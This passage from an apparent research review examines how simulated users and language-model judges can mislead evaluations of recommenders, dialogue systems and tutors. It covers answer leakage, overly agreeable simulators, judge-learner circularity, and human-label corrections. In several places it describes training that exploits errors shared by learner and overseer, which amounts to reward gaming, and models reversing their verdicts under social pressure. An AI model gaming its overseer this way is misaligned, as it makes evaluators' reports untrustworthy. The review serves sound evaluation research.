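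SimUSER may also favor LightGCN, because both use a graph of users and items to measure similarity. When the researchers computed nDCG from the agents' choices instead of real ratings, LightGCN's score rose from 0.423 to 0.465, while the score for matrix factorization fell from 0.226 to 0.213. The recommenders' ranking didn't change. The shared use of a graph could explain the shifts in score, but so could chance or errors in the offline scores.

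Bougie and Watanabe had GPT-4o rate how human the agents seemed. For films, SimUSER scored 4.41 out of 5, and its two rivals scored about 3. GPT-4o is closely related to GPT-4o-mini, so it may have rated the agents generously, as judges did with related models in the research on preference leakage. That could raise the scores, but it is less likely to explain the difference between the agents if they all ran on the same model.

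The most valuable evidence comes from 55 live A/B tests of a food recommender, which mainly measured how many pages people visited. SimUSER's estimates correlated better with the real results than those of the two rival agents. Real users determined these results, so agreement between the agents and a recommender can't explain the correlation. But the correlation doesn't measure how often SimUSER would pick the better of two versions. If some tests ran on much busier parts of the service than others, a simulator could predict those differences and still choose poorly between versions within a test.

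The researchers also used SimUSER to choose the recommender's settings. They report these averages for online performance:

| How the settings were chosen | Pages visited | Share of items viewed | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing settings | 3.21 | 0.521 | 3.82 |
| Best nDCG on stored data | 3.26 | 0.535 | 3.86 |
| Best result with SimUSER | 3.87 | 0.561 | 4.09 |

Choosing by SimUSER increased the number of pages visited by 21%, compared with 2% for nDCG. This would be a large practical benefit if confirmed, but the figures have no margins of error. The satisfaction score is also hard to interpret, because elsewhere in the paper it comes from interviewing the agents. The weak result for nDCG contrasts with its success on Krauth and colleagues' simulated audiences, although they also found that small improvements in nDCG bring little benefit.

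### Conversations that gave away the answer

A conversational recommender asks what someone is looking for and refines its suggestions as they reply. iEvaLM, a widely used simulator for such systems, gives a language model a target film and has it talk to the recommender for up to five turns. The recommender succeeds if it suggests the target. The conversation continues one recorded earlier between two people.

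In *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) found that the target's title often leaked to the recommender, either because the recorded conversation already mentioned it or because the simulated user revealed it. A real user wouldn't reveal it, because someone who can already name the film doesn't need a recommendation. The researchers recalculated the scores without the successes that involved a leak. The table shows how often each recommender's top suggestion was the target in conversations from the OpenDialKG dataset.

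| Recommender | Original score | Score without leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 42.5% | 12.7% |
| UniCRS | 28.0% | 16.7% |
| BARCOR | 27.3% | 19.8% |
| KBRD | 26.9% | 8.6% |

ChatGPT fell from first place to third, and BARCOR rose from third to first. But when the target only had to be among the top 50 suggestions, ChatGPT still led by a wide margin, with 91%. The corrected scores are also only approximate. A few scores elsewhere in the results rose after the correction, although removing successes should only lower a success rate.

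Most successes came in the first turn, before the simulated user's replies could have any effect. In those cases, the test measured how well the recommender used an old conversation between two people.

Zhu and colleagues then built a simulated user that knows only the target's attributes, such as its genre, until the recommender finds it. On another dataset, ReDial, UniCRS and ChatGPT had each made the target their top suggestion 22% of the time under iEvaLM. With the new simulator, UniCRS dropped to 7% and ChatGPT only to 21%, a threefold difference that the leaks had hidden.

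Even when the title is hidden, a simulated user and a language-model recommender share knowledge of well-known films, because both were trained on a lot of text about them. If the simulated user describes a film by the attributes that reviews usually mention, the recommender may identify it immediately. A real person might instead ask for something like a film they half remember from childhood. ChatGPT's lead may therefore be smaller with real people. But broad knowledge of films also helps a recommender serve real people, so the lead isn't necessarily circular.

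*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still lists leakage among the main problems, because simulated users repeat titles from their own viewing histories word for word.

### Users who like almost everything

Language models also express different preferences from people and talk about different things. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated users with data from real ones on five tasks. It used only films released by 2021, so that the models' training data would cover them.

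When asked to name films, simulated users kept choosing the same popular ones. Yoon's team measured variety by entropy, which is higher when mentions are spread over more films. People on Reddit scored 11.73, equivalent to mentioning about 3,400 films equally often. GPT-4 scored 4.78, equivalent to about 27 films, when given only a name and a title such as "Ms." Giving it part of a real person's history raised the score to 9.50, or about 720 films.

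The simulated users were also too positive. For each of 400 films, the researchers asked 100 simulated users whether they had liked it, and compared the share of positive answers with the film's average rating from real people. For well-known films, the correlation was only 0.24 with GPT-4, and an older model's answers were all positive. Telling some simulated users to be picky raised GPT-4's correlation to 0.75. SimUSER uses the same technique, setting each agent's pickiness according to the real person's average rating.

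Simulated users' bias toward famous films is mostly ordinary inaccuracy, like the excessive politeness of simulated τ-bench customers, but it can become circular. A recommender built on a language model may share the bias, because it has read more about those films. The simulated user will then approve of its suggestions, even though a person who has already seen all the famous films would not.

Studies disagree about how serious the problem is. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, simulated users accept most film suggestions regardless of their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half. *Concept* (2024) defends simulated users as a reliable alternative to people. Two human evaluators checked its simulator and found that it accepted a clearly unsuitable recommendation in only 7.44% of cases.

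These findings are compatible. People also turn down films that match their request, perhaps because they have already seen them or aren't in the mood, so a simulated user can reject every clear mismatch and still accept too many films. The 7.44% figure is also less reassuring if it is a share of all recommendations. If only a tenth of recommendations were clearly unsuitable, the simulator would have accepted about three quarters of the unsuitable ones.

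A more demanding test is whether simulated users react as people do when a recommender gets worse. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 shopping conversations between 897 people and two recommenders. One was designed to be helpful, while the other was instructed to be confusing and given a worse search. The bad recommender lowered people's satisfaction from 0.38 to 0.23 and raised their frustration from 0.06 to 0.16.

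This design can expose a simulator that has only learned to imitate conversations with one recommender. All three simulators that Meshi and colleagues tested differed noticeably from people. The two that used real conversations, as examples or for training, adapted more realistically to an unfamiliar recommender than the one that relied only on written instructions.

### Explanations trained on simulated ratings

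Simulated feedback can train a recommender as well as test it. Some recommenders add a short explanation to each suggestion, such as "My skin feels softer and smooth as it absorbs quickly" for a skin cream. In *HF4Rec*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three existing models that write such explanations, using ratings from a language model that scored each explanation from 1 to 3 for how informative and how persuasive it was. Each model produced several explanations for the same item and was trained to make those that scored above the group's average more likely.

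GPT-3.5 Turbo then graded the trained models on the same two criteria, and all of them had improved. Since a language model had also supplied the training scores, this shows only that the models had learned to produce explanations that language models rate highly. After training, the explanations also had more in common with what real customers had written about the products, and ten university students rated a sample of them higher, which are both more convincing signs of improvement.

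The students and the language model each rated explanations of 30 recommendations from each of two datasets. The published table mislabels its columns, but the model's averages can be identified from their decimals because it rated each explanation only once. There are twelve comparisons between the original writers and those trained on both criteria, covering three writers, two datasets and two criteria. The students' average score rose in all twelve, by a mean of 0.34 points. The model's scores rose by a mean of 0.46.

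Circularity could account for the extra 0.12 points, but they are weak evidence of it. The model had given the original explanations lower scores than the students had, so it had more room to raise them. People evidently saw most of the improvement too. The model also agreed with individual students about as well as they agreed with one another, with correlations of around 0.4 in both cases.

Tang and colleagues treat the students as representative of the people who will read the explanations, but the students weren't shopping. They judged whether a sentence would make someone want to buy a product, not whether it was true. A program can get top marks for claiming that a skin cream softened its skin, even though it has never used the cream. Neither kind of rater would penalize the claim for being false, though a customer who bought the cream might.

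### When failure in a simulation is informative

As with a same-model test, success with simulated users doesn't prove that a recommender will work with real ones. Krauth and colleagues argue that failure is still strong evidence against a recommender, because academic recommenders are usually general-purpose tools for predicting ratings, and one that fails in a simplified world probably needs more work.

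The iEvaLM results support this argument. On ReDial, KBRD and BARCOR made the target their top suggestion only about 3% of the time, even though some conversations contained its title. Real users would give fewer such hints, so these recommenders seem unlikely to do better with people. A recommender that can't satisfy simulated users who like almost everything also seems unlikely to do better with real ones.

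But Krauth's own experiments contain a counterexample. In the environment with fixed tastes, recommending the highest-rated items to everyone was no better than guessing, because the researchers had given each topic the same average appeal. Yet Yao and colleagues found that most real MovieLens users prefer popular films, and recommending the highest-rated items clearly beat random recommendations in SimUSER. A team that dropped the method after Krauth's simulation would have rejected it for failing to find a pattern that the simulator didn't contain. The simple averaging learner in the rank-one example would have been rejected too.

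A method's failure with simulated users is therefore good evidence against it only if those users are at least as easy to serve as real people. An agreeable user who reveals the film's title meets this condition for nearly any recommender. A user whose taste is computed as a dot product meets it for matrix factorization, but not for a method that relies on habits the formula leaves out.

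## Checks that show whether a simulated result depends on shared error

Researchers can often find out whether a good simulated result depends on shared error before they pay for a full human study. The cheapest check requires only a careful description of the experiment, but the most reliable checks involve human participants.

### Listing what the programs share

A researcher can start by listing what the learner, the simulated overseer and the final score share, such as response models, features, pretraining, labels and prompts. Balog and Zhai see simulated users as useful partly because they make assumptions about people explicit, and this list is a good place to state those assumptions.

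*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, discloses that its agents and judges all come from one model family. It also discloses that human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in one test set, and that a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Readers can therefore tell that the agreement figures mostly compare a judge with a model's labels rather than with people's.

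A list shows where programs could share errors, but not how much those errors affect the result. It can also miss a resemblance nobody knew about. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the two with the most similar errors came from different companies.

### Random and mismatched overseers

Random feedback contains no information, so if a method still appears to work with a random overseer, its gain doesn't come from the feedback. Yuan and colleagues ran this check by replacing their student teachers with random choices, and the teacher-aware learner's advantage disappeared.

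In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a share of human comparisons. Swapping half of them leaves the labels with no information. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model was used to select the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of them. As that number grew, the reward model trained on random labels gave its selections higher scores, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored those same selections no higher.

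Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool always raises the score used to choose it. If the overseer also supplies the final score, the results will therefore show progress even if its feedback is worthless.

Training a reward model on random labels also doesn't make its preferences random. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, because the reward model relied more on length when the labels gave it nothing to learn. If the final judge also favored long answers, the evaluation could show a gain that the feedback didn't cause. A random-overseer control would reveal this.

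This control can't show whether useful feedback also contains shared error, because randomizing the feedback removes both the useful information and the error. A mismatched overseer helps because it gives informative feedback that doesn't follow the learner's response model. For instance, it might judge clips by regret when the learner assumes summed reward. It should be about as accurate as the original overseer, since otherwise a worse result might only reflect worse information.

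If a method keeps its lead when the simulated overseer differs from the learner's assumptions in several ways, the lead probably doesn't depend on one formula. In the grid experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues, a different learner came first with each of the three trainers, so no learner would have passed this check. Passing doesn't rule out all shared error, because a mismatched overseer can still share features or pretraining with the learner. The mismatch also has to be one that people might plausibly show. If a method failed with an overseer that judges only the first frame of each clip, that would be little evidence of how it would do with people.

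### Training on one simulator and testing on others

Dialogue researchers worked on this problem long before language models played customers. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, criticized the usual practice of training and testing a system on the same simulated user. They built three simulated users from 697 recorded conversations between people and travel-booking systems:

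- The bigram user chooses a reply based only on the system's last action.
- The Levin user also follows some conventions of conversation.
- The Pietquin user adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

The researchers used Q-learning to train a flight-booking strategy on each one. A strategy earned 25 points for each of four details it obtained, such as the destination, and another 25 for each detail it confirmed. It lost one point per system action.

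The strategy trained on the bigram user scored 129.9 with that user, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system, but only 62.9 with the Pietquin user. It had learned to repeat a detail back without asking anything, which often got a reply from the bigram user but rarely from the Pietquin user. The reverse test was uninformative because all three strategies did about equally well with the bigram user. A second simulator therefore has to be realistic enough to expose this kind of weakness.

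Cross-testing also missed a fault that all three simulators shared. Each strategy opened by asking for all four details at once, while the real systems asked for 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time. Real callers would probably have become confused or hung up, but none of the simulated users did.

Schatzmann and colleagues also tested whether real conversations went better when the system happened to act like the learned strategy. The correlation was highest for the strategy trained on the Pietquin user (0.28), then the Levin user (0.21) and the bigram user (0.16). This check uses real people's behavior without recruiting anyone, but it provides little evidence about actions that no recorded system took, such as asking for everything at once.

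In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) added the human test that the earlier study lacked. They built six simulated users for a restaurant-booking task. Three followed hand-written rules, and three had learned their behavior from recorded conversations. The researchers trained a system on each simulator and tested every system on all six. They also had about 100 online workers try each system and say whether it had solved their problem. In the table, the average for the other five simulators was calculated from the published success rates.

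| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Solved, according to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, template sentences | 98% | 79% | 81% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90% | 94% | 91% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Learned, template sentences | 99% | 54% | 78% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 94% | 50% | 82% |
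| Learned, end to end | 77% | 40% | 61% |

Success with a system's own simulator had a rank correlation of −0.09 with people's verdicts, so it was useless for ranking the systems. Success with the other five simulators had a correlation of 0.83 and gave the same best system as people's verdicts did. The exact order in the middle is uncertain because there were only six systems and the human figures have margins of five to seven points.

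The cross-test was less reliable for absolute scores. It underestimated the systems trained on learned simulators by 21 to 32 points, partly because they did badly with all three rule-based users. An average over simulators depends on which ones the researcher includes, and including three variants of one design gives that design triple weight.

### Related and unrelated overseers of equal accuracy

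A more direct test changes how closely the overseer resembles the learner while keeping the overseer's accuracy the same. It needs at least two learners and two overseers, each related to one of the learners.

Suppose overseer A is related to learner A, and overseer B to learner B. Overseer A gives learner A a win rate of 60% and learner B a win rate of 50%, both against the same reference answers. Overseer B gives them 54% and 56%. Learner A is 10 points ahead under overseer A and 2 points behind under overseer B. Half of this 12-point difference, or 6 points, is the average bonus for being related. The learners' real quality and each overseer's general leniency cancel out of the calculation. The preference-leakage score works in much the same way.

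Equal accuracy matters because a more accurate overseer also separates good answers from bad ones more sharply. Eisenstein and colleagues came close to this ideal by training reward models that were almost equally accurate but came from different pretraining runs. With commercial models, researchers can only look for pairs that happen to be equally accurate.

An error that both overseers share with both learners also cancels out, so a bonus of zero shows only that the two overseers treat the learners alike. People might still disagree with both overseers.

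### Asking people to rank the methods

A review of AI tutors from October 2026 recommends combining tests across models with evidence from people. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies, of which 14 used simulated students and only 10 measured whether real people had learned anything. The review names five hazards of simulated students:

| Hazard | What goes wrong |
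| --- | --- |
| Fake confusion | The simulated student acts confused without lacking any knowledge, or recovers too quickly |
| Answer leakage | It has answers or information that a real student wouldn't have |
| Profile leakage | The written profile dictates its answers directly |
| Simulator-judge circularity | The same or closely related models play the student, set the reward or judge the lesson |
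| Mismatched learning | Its mistakes, requests for help or speed of learning differ from those of real students |

All five can make a tutor look better than it is, but most are simple inaccuracies rather than circularity. For circularity, the review recommends evaluating with other models and validating the results independently with human judges or real students. Both are necessary because other models can reveal the peculiarities of one model family but not an error that all models share, such as the patience of the simulated travellers.

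A check against human ratings should test a simulator's ranking separately from its scores, because a simulator can move closer to people's scores while becoming almost useless for choosing between kinds of feedback. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with 321 Japanese high-school students who had rated AI feedback on their biology answers. Adding personality traits to Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions cut its average error from 0.46 to 0.38 on a three-point scale, but its rank correlation with the students' average ratings fell from 0.53 to 0.10. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same change improved both measures.

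Researchers can also check whether a simulator leads to the same decisions as real data. In *PARASTUDENT*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming students' successive homework attempts and the advice they got from an AI tutor, to predict which exchanges would lead students to use the advice successfully. The best model scored a real high-uptake exchange above a low-uptake one about 80% of the time. Models that were only instructed to act like students did so 51% to 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. However, GPT-4.1 judged whether students had followed the advice in both the real and simulated data, so some of the match could come from its errors.

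Ranking methods that perform similarly takes many human comparisons. If people prefer method A to method B 55% of the time, 400 comparisons put A's share about two standard errors above 50%. If they prefer it 53% of the time, the same certainty takes about 1,100 comparisons, or roughly $1,400 at the price Banerjee and colleagues used. The human test should also include some methods that scored low in simulation, because otherwise it can't show whether any of them are good.

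### Correcting a simulated score with human labels

If a team can afford only a few hundred human labels, it can use them to correct the simulated score. A *human anchor sample* is a small set of cases that both people and the simulated overseer judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine such a sample with many machine predictions. The resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the program that made the predictions, so they hold even if it shares the learner's errors. For an average score, the calculation is

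estimate = simulated mean on the large set + average of (human − simulated) on the anchor sample

Suppose a simulated overseer approves 70% of 10,000 answers. On another 400 answers, people approve 58% and the overseer approves 69%. The human rate is 11 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 59%.

How precise this is depends on how often the overseer and the people disagree on individual answers. With N simulated verdicts and n paired cases,

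(standard error)² = Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − simulated) / n

For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance of the difference is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average difference. Both overseers in this table approve 44 more of the 400 answers than people do:

| Method | Only the overseer approves | Only people approve | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected, 26% disagreement | 74 | 30 | 0.025 |
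| Corrected, 13.5% disagreement | 49 | 5 | 0.018 |
| The 400 human labels alone | | | 0.025 |

At 26% disagreement, the 10,000 simulated verdicts add nothing to the 400 human labels. At 13.5% disagreement, the estimate is as precise as one from about 740 human labels.

A refinement gives the simulated verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean on the large set − simulated mean on the anchor sample)

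This estimate equals the original one when λ = 1 and uses only the human labels when λ = 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that it is unbiased for any fixed λ and, with a suitable λ, at least as precise as human labels alone. In the case with 26% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.47, which lowers the standard error to 0.022.

The anchor sample has to be random. If people label only the answers the overseer found difficult, the correction won't suit the rest. The method also corrects just the average, so a learner that trains on the individual verdicts will still learn their errors.

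### How many labels a judge can save

In practice, the savings in human labels have been modest. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used a closely related method to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot to another. The share of human labels it saves is the square of the correlation between human and simulated verdicts. Judges without fine-tuning saved up to 12.2%, and judges fine-tuned on human labels for other chatbots saved up to 24.8%, which imply correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50. In the example above, with the best weight, the overseer with 26% disagreement would save about 21% and the one with 13.5% disagreement about 54%, so the second case is optimistic.

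Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited simulated verdicts. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Human labels therefore remain necessary for evaluating new models that may be better than any available judge, which is where people would most like to avoid collecting them.

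Even a judge with high agreement may save few labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge rejects five of the correct answers and accepts five of the ten incorrect ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, but its correlation with the truth is only 0.44, so it would save about 20% of the labels.

High agreement does not rule out a large bias either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. Without further information, such a judge can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart.

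Shared error can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the judge accepts 90 of A's answers (70 correct and 20 wrong) but only 80 of B's (70 correct and 10 wrong). Model A ranks higher despite being less accurate because it shares more mistakes with the judge.

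### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Researchers sometimes want to stop collecting human labels for a task altogether. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced, asks whether a model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

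1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and the left-out annotator match the others. Whichever matches better gets a point, and both get one if they tie.
3. Test whether the model's share of points is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

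Calderon and colleagues set the allowance ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The choice can decide the result. Suppose the model gets a point on 80 of 100 items and the annotator on 85. The model's shortfall of 0.05 is significantly smaller than 0.2 (t = −2.5), so the model would win against this annotator with the allowance for experts. It would lose with the allowance for crowdworkers, because the shortfall is not significantly smaller than 0.1 (t = −0.8).

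On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, when given only instructions. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the experts' majority 68% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. A model is unlikely to pass when annotators often disagree, so failing doesn't prove that the model is a worse judge than the annotators.

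The original test suits data in which the same people annotate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing small panels of human labels, replacing one label with the model's, and checking whether the panel's agreement falls. About 100 items were often enough, and language models passed in about half the cases.

Both tests measure agreement with people, which can be high even if the overseer shares the learner's errors. They can reveal circularity only if the test items are the learner's own outputs. An overseer that passes when tested on texts written by people or other models may still overrate the outputs of a learner that resembles it.

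### Measuring the correction again after training

An anchor sample measures the overseer's error on one set of outputs. Training then changes the learner's outputs, and the overstatement formula from the first section implies that optimization favors outputs on which the learner and the overseer make the same errors. The correction from the earlier sample will therefore usually be too small.

AlpacaFarm shows that a correction measured before training can fail afterwards. Before reinforcement learning on simulated labels, the learner's human win rate was 7 points higher than its simulated one. After training, the simulated win rate was 47%, so adding 7 points would have predicted a human win rate of 54%. The best learner trained this way had a human win rate of 43%, which means the simulator now overestimated the win rate instead of underestimating it.

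The same problem affects comparisons between methods. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these comparisons are more fragile than a single model's score, because a correction may not work equally well for both models. Each method therefore needs its own anchor sample, drawn from its learner's outputs after training.

Choosing a winner with an anchor sample also makes that sample's estimate of the winner too high on average. Suppose a team compares 20 equally good versions of a learner, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.018. The highest estimate will be about 0.034 too high on average, because the team selected the version whose error happened to be most favorable. Fresh human labels on the chosen version remove this bias.

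### People as a changing standard

All of these corrections treat human answers as the target, and one objection is that human answers aren't stable enough for that. The best recent evidence comes from *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped for another. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people read pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one and explained why. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. People failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected.

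This is good evidence that people's explanations are unreliable, but it doesn't show that their choices were arbitrary. The swap came after the choice, and the page no longer showed the two answers side by side, so someone could have chosen carefully and then trusted what the page showed. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again, without a reminder of their first answer, would be a better test of stability. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is more worrying for anyone who collects labels.

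Language models aren't a fixed standard either. Wu let 15 of them pick an answer, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when it had given its choice without reasons. Under explicit social pressure, 13 models changed their verdicts at a median rate of 91%.

The effect on a comparison depends on whether the instability is random or systematic. If people flip one answer in five at random, a method that truly wins 70% of the time will appear to win 62%, and one that wins 60% will appear to win 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it takes more labels, but the order stays the same. Systematic influences, such as a layout that makes long answers look thorough, can change the order.

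It therefore makes sense to treat a human anchor sample as evidence of what a particular group says when asked a particular question. The sample is still the right comparison for a simulated overseer meant to predict those answers. But the answers may not reflect real quality. For tasks such as coding or teaching, tests of the finished program or of what students learned can help show whether they do.

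### A reporting checklist

Some of these checks are established practice in at least one field. The others are inferences from the cases described here, and no study has tested whether using them makes simulated results more reliable.

| What to report | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer's model, version and prompt, and everything it shares with the learner and the final score | Established practice, though often incomplete |
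| Results on simulators that played no part in training | Established in dialogue research |
| Human labels on a random sample of outputs, with a corrected score and its standard error | Established statistical method |
| How often people agree with one another, as well as with the overseer | Established practice |
| Results with a random overseer | Inference, from the random-teacher and swapped-label experiments |
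| Results with an overseer that breaks the learner's response model | Inference, from the experiments with different trainers |
| Results with related and unrelated overseers of similar accuracy | Inference, from the reward-model and preference-leakage experiments |
| A separate anchor sample for each method, collected after training | Inference, from AlpacaFarm and the assumptions behind the correction |
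| A human ranking that includes methods the simulator rejected | Inference, from cases where a simulator understated a method |
| Repeated judgements by the same people on some of the cases | Inference, from the choice-blindness experiment |
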